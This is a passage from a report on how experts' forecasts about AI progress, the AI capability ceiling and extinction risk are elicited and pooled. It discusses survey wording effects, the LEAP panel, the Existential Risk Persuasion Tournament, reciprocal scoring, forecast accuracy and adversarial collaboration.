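The clinicians' ranking of the patients hardly changed. The mean probabilities for the eight cases correlated at 0.99 across the two scales, and both groups called about a third of the cases dangerous. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had treated the probabilities like points on a rating scale. The answers showed which patients the clinicians considered more dangerous, but the numbers had little absolute meaning.

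In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) surveyed 409 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about summaries of real cases. A response scale with more small probabilities still produced lower estimates, even when the clinicians had been taught how to make such judgements, and even when they estimated how many patients out of a group would be violent. Asking for a frequency in this way also produced lower estimates than asking for a probability. Yet clinicians considered a patient a higher risk when a given likelihood was stated as a frequency, perhaps because it brought more frightening images to mind.

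Other research has found that the numerical format affects people's estimates. Hazard and Peterson, in *Odds Versus Probabilities for Categorical Events*, tested whether people give more extreme answers as odds than as probabilities, and found a significant difference among 50 subjects. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people sometimes gave lower estimates of avalanche risk with frequencies than with percentages, though whether the frequencies counted slopes or days made no significant difference.

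These studies show that the wording of a question affects experts' estimates, but not how large the effect is when the probabilities are tiny. The clinicians' mean changed by a factor of about 2, and they were judging events that most of them thought fairly likely. Someone who has no clear number in mind for human extinction could change their estimate by much more. Until someone tests AI experts in both formats, we can't tell how much of their disagreement about extinction is about AI and how much comes from different ways of turning "very unlikely" into a number.

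### When AI researchers expect human-level AI

Surveys have asked AI researchers the same question about dates in several ways. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and in 2025 they published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The forecasts are mostly of historical interest now that there is a newer survey from 2024, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. But the 2023 survey is still useful for its experiments with wording.

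In this survey, the pooled forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, 69 years later. Grace and colleagues put the two questions to different participants. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the second date should be about the same as the first or earlier.

The two questions also differed in other ways. Before answering the question about occupations, participants gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job may have led them to give later dates. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know which difference mattered, but the gap was more than 60 years in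 each of their three surveys since 2016.

They also varied what participants had to fill in. Half gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. For human-level performance on all tasks, the 50 percent point was 34 years away under the first method and 17 years away under the second. The fixed periods may have acted as anchors, because a list that ends at 50 years suggests that a date that far away is reasonable.

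In a third, less direct approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to estimate what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolated from the answers.

| What the researchers estimated | Years from 2023 to human level |
|---|---|
| All tasks, both formats combined | 24 |
| All tasks, probabilities for fixed years | 34 |
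| All tasks, years for fixed probabilities | 17 |
| All occupations, both formats combined | 93 |
| Progress so far in their own field, extrapolated | 19 |

The pooled dates also depend on choices that the participants never saw. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three points each person gave, then averaged the curves with a linear pool. Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that both steps require judgement calls.

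Wording changed these dates by factors of 2 to 4, far less than it changed the public's estimates of extinction. But a factor of 2 could matter a great deal for the ceiling if experts answer in orders of magnitude, because doubling an answer from 6 to 12 orders raises the ceiling a million-fold.

Questions about extinction gave more consistent results. Grace and colleagues used three wordings, and the median answer to each was either 5 or 10 percent. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance ranged from 41 to 51 percent. But researchers answered all three versions in percentages, so these results don't show how they would have answered in odds.

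### The closest surveys have come to the ceiling

No large survey appears to have asked experts how far AI could improve before reaching a limit. Davidson's interviews about ways to improve on the brain come closest, but they were an informal source for a model, not a survey with published answers.

Among the large surveys, Grace and colleagues came closest to asking about a capability ceiling. They asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans in all professions within a given time after machines could do every task. The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 60 percent for thirty years, the latter up from 50 percent in 2016.

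These answers put a lower bound on the probability of a high ceiling. Anyone who gives a 60 percent chance that AI becomes vastly better than humans within thirty years must give at least the same chance that such AI is possible. The remaining 40 percent could reflect a low ceiling or slow progress towards a high one. We also don't know what participants meant by "vastly better", which could be compatible with 3 orders of magnitude of effective compute or with 13.

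For a related question about speed, the researchers read an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that it had about an even chance of being broadly correct. This doesn't settle much about the ceiling either, since progress could accelerate that much and stop soon afterwards.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

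*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a more regular survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The panel, known as LEAP, started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It sends out questions monthly and plans to continue until 2028, so it can score many of the forecasts and see how people change their minds.

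Panellists explain their answers in writing and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. For unknown quantities, they give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. This lets the institute separate each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. Across all such questions in those surveys, uncertainty made up 49 percent of the total variation and disagreement 51 percent.

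This split shows how much the choice of pooling rule matters. A quantile average leaves out the disagreement, so if the 49 percent is a share of the variance, the quantile average would have a standard deviation at most 70 percent as large as the linear pool's.

The experts disagreed widely on some questions. A quarter of them thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in at least half of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10 percent. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter gave more than 81 percent and another quarter less than 30 percent. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, the median expert forecast a score of 75 percent by 2030, while 23 percent of the experts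 forecast at least 90 percent. Profession explained little of the spread, since Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely significant. Explaining it will therefore require examining the experts' arguments.

The survey also gave experts a questionable anchor. When the panel forecast the share of US work hours in which people would use generative AI, the institute told them the current figure was 2 percent. A later version of the source for that figure gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent, with a midpoint of 4.1. The median forecast for 2030 was 18 percent, which is nine times the figure the experts saw but about four times the revised midpoint. We can't tell what they would have forecast if they had seen 4.1 percent.

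### Forecasts about AI research

The panel's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, was about AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute designed it to learn how AI that improves AI might cause an explosion in capabilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

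The jump was less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the four leading models had previously solved one problem each, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. Still, the typical expert had expected this score to take five years. A quarter of the superforecasters on the panel were much closer, predicting at least 60 percent by 2030.

Other questions in that survey covered the growth of the industry. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to reach 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, compared with 36 in 2024. The median expert also gave a 50 percent chance that by the end of 2032 three companies would each have at most five employees and be worth at least $10 billion. These forecasts are relevant to how much research AI might do and how much computing power it would have, but they are not estimates of how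 far self-improvement could go.

### Forecasts of AGI

The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, included questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance of 2065 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

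The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. With an 80 percent chance of that, the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50 = 40 percent. It doesn't reach 50 percent until the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, which happens around 2057 or 2058 if we draw a straight line between 2050 and 2065. This calculation treats the medians of separate answers as if they came from one person. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes a typical expert's uncertainty, not how much the experts disagree.

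The panel did better on another near-term question. The research organisation METR measures AI models by how long human experts need for the software tasks the models can complete. When the survey began, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so the forecast had nearly come true with more than seven months to go. The median expert expected models to reach 8-hour tasks in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037.

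The institute also repeated a question from its first survey about how AI will compare with earlier technologies by 2040. Panellists spread their probabilities over a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level, despite rapid progress in AI during the nine months between surveys.

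### Predicting the world or predicting the panel

One of LEAP's most quoted results came from a question that many people misunderstood, including Murphy and colleagues, who reported it. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one in 2030 as the closest match to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average expert's answer for this scenario, 23 percent, as the chance that it would happen. The online post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) raised the problem, and titotal worked out its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

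The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose an expert thinks the rapid scenario has a 23 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose it if it comes true and 20 percent to choose it if it doesn't. The average share is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. That is the expert's best answer because the institute scores forecasts by their squared error. If it used the absolute error, the best answer would be 20 percent. An expert who has the same view of the panel but answers 23 percent must believe that the rapid scenario has only a 4 percent chance.

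The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't fix the answers, because nobody knows how many panellists misread the question. At least one superforecaster admitted to doing so. The description of the scenarios was three and a half pages long and didn't end with a reminder of what the panel had to predict.

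The institute had a good reason for asking about the panel. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a forecast of the panel's vote is easier to score than a forecast of the world. Ezra Karger of the institute also objected that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several kinds of support. titotal accepted this but suggested asking experts both what they believe and how they think the panel will vote. That seems better, since the institute could still score the forecast of the vote, and readers could see what the experts believe. The 2026 AGI question is less confusing because it asks for a probability, but it also combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel.

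The first critic also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Experts who expected less progress than that still had to choose one of the three scenarios, so the results can't show how many held that view. A survey that offered 10³, 10⁶ and 10¹² as possible ceilings would have the same flaw, because it would count someone who believes the ceiling is 10 as a supporter of 10³.

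A summary can mislead even when its numbers are correct. In February 2026 the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the median member of the public. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of them expected an early win for reasons that had little to do with forecasting skill: the human score came from a single round in 2024, many questions were about weather, sports and financial data, and developers could enter so many systems that one might win by chance. The institute's full report had included these reservations.

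Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its point is fair. Two people can give the same date, one because they expect AI to become excellent at forecasting and the other because they think the test is easy to beat. According to *The copier line* (2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, and Good Judgment again replied that the human scores were two years old. We therefore can't infer much about a person's view of AI from an early date on this test unless we also know their view of the test.

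### How to ask about very wide ranges

A survey about the ceiling would first have to define which ceiling is meant. One possible question is "By how many orders of magnitude could AI software improve, with today's training compute, before it stops improving?" Experts would then give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, all as powers of ten. Asking for quantiles is better than offering a list of ranges, because a list suggests which answers are reasonable. For small probabilities, an interviewer could first ask, for example, whether the chance is nearer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and then narrow it down.

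The evidence for this advice is incomplete. LEAP routinely uses quantiles, and Grace and colleagues found that fixing the probabilities instead of the years halved the estimated time to human-level AI, but their experiment did not show which version is more accurate. Nobody appears to have tested the use of powers of ten in questions to experts about the ceiling.

Examples can help people who have no feeling for such numbers, if they cover both ends of the range. Slovic and Monahan suggested linking a probability scale to events with well-known frequencies, much as the Forecasting Research Institute later did in its "1 in X" questions. For the ceiling, a low example could be the 2 orders of magnitude by which training efficiency for GPT-2-level models improved in three years, and a high one could be the 17 orders at the top of Davidson and colleagues' estimate. Examples need to be chosen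 carefully, because they may have caused much of the drop in estimates in the institute's experiment. A survey could measure their influence by giving randomly chosen groups different examples, but this remains untested for experts on AI.

It is also better not to make people divide 100 percent among fixed outcomes when some may be extremely unlikely. With five outcomes, respondents may start from an equal split of 20 percent each. The requirement also affects how answers are pooled. Murphy and colleagues used means instead of medians for the scenario question so that the results would still add up to 100 percent, but a few high answers can dominate the mean for a rare outcome.

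However, the one relevant comparison doesn't show that such questions inflate small probabilities. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, 38 percent gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Slightly more gave extinction at least that chance when asked about it separately. The wording also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

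The best-supported advice is to ask each question in two formats. Experiments on clinicians, AI researchers and the public found that the format changes the answer, which a survey with only one format would not reveal. Nobody seems to have tested whether people give better estimates after they see that their own answers conflict. The institute could have asked someone who answered both 5 percent and 1 in 15 million whether human extinction is really less likely than a particular newborn becoming president. Such comparisons may be easier than absolute numbers, given how well the clinicians' rankings held up.

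The same check would work for the ceiling. An interviewer could ask for the maximum improvement in effective compute twice, first as a factor and then as a number of years of progress at the recent pace of about tenfold a year. An expert who says "a thousand times" and "fifteen years" has given answers that differ by 12 orders of magnitude, the same gap as between the two experts in the earlier pooling example. The interviewer can then ask which answer the expert would keep, and why.

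## A forecasting tournament: the spread of answers, persuasion and later accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It tried to give participants a reason to resolve their disagreements, which surveys don't do, by paying 80 superforecasters and 89 experts both for accuracy and for persuading each other. The questions were about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, not about capability ceilings. But the XPT tested whether argument can narrow a gap of many orders of magnitude, and three years later its results showed how accurate each side had been.

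The tournament had four stages. Participants first made individual forecasts, then revised them and wrote out their reasons in teams, where superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. They could earn money for accurate forecasts, persuasive reasons, and correct predictions of what other participants would forecast. The institute defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

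The experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. If worried experts were more likely to sign up and stay, the results exaggerate how worried experts in general were.

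### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The usual scoring rules are nearly useless for forecasts of human extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who gave extinction a 3 percent chance gets a Brier score of 0.0009, and someone who gave it 0.38 percent gets 0.00001. That difference is too small to motivate anyone, and forecasters would wait at least 75 years to be paid. Survival also would not show who was right, because both forecasters thought it very likely (97 and 99.6 percent).

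The XPT used reciprocal scoring, in which organisers split skilled forecasters into separate groups and ask each person to predict another group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger rewards, which organisers can pay within days. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal-scoring question, so that people state both what they believe and what they expect others to say.

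Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why rewarding people for predicting each other's answers could encourage honest work. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three answers match. They could all write 0 without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who alone changed their answer would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, the only stable outcome is for all three to write 500 million.

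This argument assumes that everyone who does the careful work expects the others to reach the same answer. That is doubtful when experts differ by many orders of magnitude. The mathematical model in the same paper shows what can go wrong. A forecaster submits an answer f, cares about the truth with strength α, and gets a prize of strength π for being close to the others' average. Leaving aside the cost of effort, the best answer is

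f = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π).

In the model, each forecaster gets independent and unbiased evidence. A forecaster's own estimate is then their best guess of the average, so they report it honestly. But suppose an expert believes the ceiling is 15 orders of magnitude away, expects the others to average 6, and cares twice as much about the prize as about the truth. The expert's best answer is then (15 + 2 × 6) ÷ 3 = 9 orders, a million times lower than the expert believes. An analyst who wants to know what experts think about the ceiling therefore has to ask for their own estimates separately.

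Private information causes a similar problem. Someone who has found an obscure but important article may ignore it, since the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 percent. A large team only helps if the person who finds the article convinces the rest of the team, because one changed forecast out of 50 hardly moves a median.

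They also tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who predicted ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win $100 prizes for being close to the actual outcomes, and another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

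| Basis of the reward | Error of the median forecast | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against reality for single best guesses. For whole distributions, it improved on the control group by about two-thirds as much as scoring against reality did, and the difference was statistically significant. Distributions matter more than best guesses for estimating the ceiling, because the width of a range is often as important as its midpoint.

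The experiment was also easier than the XPT in one important way, because the superforecasters on its panel could win money for being close to the actual outcomes. Participants were therefore predicting people who had a direct reason to be right. Nobody in the XPT had that incentive on extinction by 2100. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate careful work, but not that two groups who predict each other will arrive at the truth.

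### How far apart the answers were

The two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction differed most for the nearest date.

| Extinction caused by AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

In percentage points, the gap instead grows from 0.02 in 2030 to 2.6 in 2100. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety over the century would care about the percentage points, while the ratios show how differently the groups think about the near future.

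Differences within the groups were far larger than differences between their medians. For extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero answer. Most of the 29 AI experts gave probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but two gave probabilities orders of magnitude lower. The 15 experts on existential risk in general agreed most closely, but their answers still differed by one or two orders of magnitude.

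The interquartile range measures the spread of answers better than the distance between the extremes, because one eccentric answer can't change it much. On a logarithmic scale, it is the number of orders of magnitude between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The superforecasters' range was generally wider for 2030 than for 2100, most clearly on the questions about AI. The AI experts' answers were also more spread out for 2030, covering about 10 orders of magnitude.

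One possible reason is that a forecast for 2030 combines a guess about how dangerous advanced AI will be with a guess about how likely it is to arrive within eight years. If errors in the two guesses are independent, their product has a wider spread on a logarithmic scale than either guess alone. Another possible reason is that probabilities can't exceed 100 percent, so people who are very worried about AI bunch together near the top of the scale for 2100 but have room to differ about 2030.

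A logarithmic chart can show answers of exactly zero only at an arbitrary low value, such as 1 in a quadrillion. The interquartile range can include them because they count as the lowest answers, and their exact position doesn't matter if they make up less than a quarter of the total. A standard deviation of the logarithms has to exclude them, so it probably understates the disagreement.

An ordinary standard deviation is even less informative. According to a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters' answers about extinction from AI by 2030 had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, which is 26,000 times their median. A few high answers cause most of that spread, including one of 21.9 percent in the first stage.

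Wording may have influenced these answers too, as it did the public's. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, warned in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The background material also listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5 percent, which may have drawn people's answers closer together and hidden some of their disagreement.

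### Why few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, neither group had persuaded the other much. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute contacted a few participants again, and most of them still didn't want to change their forecasts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they had little fear of being proved wrong about the distant future. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

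This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Someone can sincerely expect AI to be harmless until it passes a certain level and very dangerous afterwards, which would also produce extreme forecasts only for later dates. People also often overestimate how similarly others think to them, whether or not they have weighed the evidence fairly.

The discussion format may also have been to blame. Participants mostly exchanged written comments with about a dozen teammates, many of whom they knew only by anonymous usernames. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime. Another wanted to set up calls to examine the assumptions behind people's forecasts.

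Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they told participants to focus on at least 15 of the 59 questions. McCluskey wanted to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. McCluskey's main success in persuading anyone was with a participant who doubted that AI could understand causality. Existing research that McCluskey pointed to made the problem seem solvable, but the participant probably had other objections that never came up.

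One sceptic thought that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with serious criticism of their views. In 2023 the institute ran a follow-up with 22 participants to test whether better discussion would help, but it too produced little agreement.

Reciprocal scoring also leaves a gap in the incentives, because people can earn the full reward for understanding their opponents without agreeing with them. A sceptic who correctly predicts that the AI experts' median will be 3 percent gets the same payment whether their own estimate is 3 percent or one in a million.

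Participants agreed much more when they could extrapolate from past records, as in their forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. For AI, they had to decide which past events were comparable. Some superforecasters compared recent progress with earlier waves of hype about AI, while McCluskey thought this comparison no longer applied. Experts estimating AI's capability ceiling face the same difficulty, since no technology has gone through 10 orders of magnitude of improvement in software alone.

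Different expectations about when human-level AI would arrive explained only part of the disagreement. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose to 1 percent. The AI experts' estimate was three times as high even without that assumption. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about how fragile civilisation is.

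One benefit of this lack of movement is that a linear pool of XPT participants' final answers still reflects most of their original disagreement. In Seaver's experiment, by contrast, the groups' pooled ranges became overconfident after discussion.

### From forecasts to a model's output

Some XPT questions covered quantities that researchers use to predict when transformative AI will arrive, so the answers could be used to see how disagreement about inputs affects a model's output. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the participants' answers into Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model released in May 2023. It estimates how much computation transformative AI would need and how soon developers could afford it, accounting for improvements in algorithms.

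| | Epoch AI's default | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34 to 91% | 6 to 11% | 6 to 20% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 according to the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
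| Chance by 2070 according to the forecasters themselves | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Growth in spending mattered most, followed closely by algorithmic progress. At 91 percent a year, spending would rise about 660-fold in ten years, while at 11 percent it would less than triple. Disagreement about a yearly rate therefore produced differences of up to 29 years in the median date.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the forecasters. Epoch AI used research that came out after the tournament closed, and the XPT question about algorithms covered only image recognition. Epoch AI's default inputs also extrapolate past trends rather than represent its staff's considered view. But at least one of the superforecasters' inputs was too low. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and a leak in 2023 put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

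The last two rows concern the chance that, by 2070, the world economy grows by more than 15 percent in a single year. Replacing Epoch AI's inputs to the model with the superforecasters' lowered the odds by a factor of 2.8. Replacing the model's answer with the superforecasters' own lowered them by a further factor of 29. For the experts, this second factor was about 10.

A similar gap appeared with Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates the computation needed by comparison with the brain and other biological systems. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a chance of about 35 percent by 2070, while their direct estimate was 3.75 percent.

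The participants evidently didn't believe that enough computation would lead to explosive economic growth, as these models assume. Agreement on spending and algorithms would have left most of this disagreement in place. Component models of the ceiling could easily have the same problem. Two experts might agree on all seven of Davidson and Houlden's gains and still disagree about whether the gains can be multiplied, or whether the list leaves out a bottleneck. An interviewer should therefore ask for the total as well as the parts. If the two don't match, the expert probably has an objection to the model that questions about the parts wouldn't reveal.

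### How accurate the forecasts were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
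|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but worse on green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times as high, and the experts' was 60 times as high. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both differences in accuracy arose because the experts expected faster progress in AI and green technology than the superforecasters did.

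Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

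Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. These two methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing the better group would have, but the median still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

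The institute had also hoped to learn whether accurate short-term forecasters hold particular views about long-term risks. The correlation between accuracy and estimates of each long-term risk was close to zero.

This result doesn't rule out a modest link. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.15 to be statistically significant, and 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which makes any real correlation look weaker. Another 2030 question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, could be more informative. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts gave it 9 percent. If it happens, the evidence will favour the experts by a factor of 9, but if it doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09.

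The participants with the best reciprocal scores, who most accurately predicted other people's forecasts, did give lower probabilities of extinction from every source. This is a poor reason to trust low estimates, because the score measures how well someone knows what other participants think. About half the participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low estimates, so someone with a low estimate could score well by assuming that others agreed. The evidence would be stronger if the same people had also been right about AI benchmarks for reasons that the rest had missed.

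### Track records and the weight of each camp

The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI questions, giving each actual outcome a probability between 2 and 4 times as high. How much this should count in the experts' favour on the future of AI depends on how independent the questions were. If they were fully independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by a factor of 65. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they may be closer to a single piece of evidence. In that case, a factor of 2.8, the geometric mean of the ratios, is more reasonable.

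Even the larger factor would have a limited effect on the pooled extinction risk. With equal weights, the linear pool of the two groups' medians is 1.7 percent. A factor of 2.8 raises the experts' weight to 74 percent and the pool to 2.3 percent, and a factor of 65 raises the pool to 3 percent.

Treating the groups as worried and unworried camps is also misleading. The experts as a group were more worried about AI and more accurate about its progress, but the more worried individuals were not more accurate overall. The most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions, so the outcomes couldn't show which of them was right about the long run. The experts' success on benchmarks had little to do with their views on extinction, so it is a poor reason to give more weight to high estimates of extinction risk.

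The XPT record is a better reason to adjust both groups' forecasts of AI progress. Both were too low, and a forecaster who gave only a 2 percent chance to something that happened within three years should probably widen their ranges as well as raise them. The record is evidence against confident low estimates of the ceiling, but it is little help in estimating how high the ceiling is.

Ord's equation for growth that levels off can be used to estimate what a longer record could add. If software efficiency now improves threefold a year and the ceiling is 1,000 times today's level, the growth rate will halve in a little over six years, when software is about 500 times better. Six years of forecasts could therefore discredit an expert who puts the ceiling at 10³, provided that nothing else speeds up or slows progress in the meantime. They would not help anyone choose between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵.

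## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together, agree beforehand what each result would mean, and publish the outcome jointly. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this with people who disagreed about the risk from AI, after its 2022 tournament had changed few minds. Nobody appears to have tried it on the capability ceiling, but one of the institute's questions came close.

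### How the method works

In most scientific disputes, one team reports a result, a rival team criticises it, and the first team replies. Each side chooses its own methods, so each can keep finding support for its theory. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative. He argued in 2003 that it would bring research closer to "the ideal of science as a cumulative social product", as Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) recall in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*.

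*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps in an adversarial collaboration. Each side first shows that it can state the other's view fairly. The two sides then agree, before anyone has seen the data, on what kinds of data would move each of them towards the other. Many teams also commit in writing at the start to publish the results whichever side they favour. The joint paper can still list their disagreements.

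A neutral arbiter often keeps the project going. Three arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they had paused heated meetings, negotiated with each camp in separate emails, and pushed busy people to meet deadlines. One analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so she could not favour either side.

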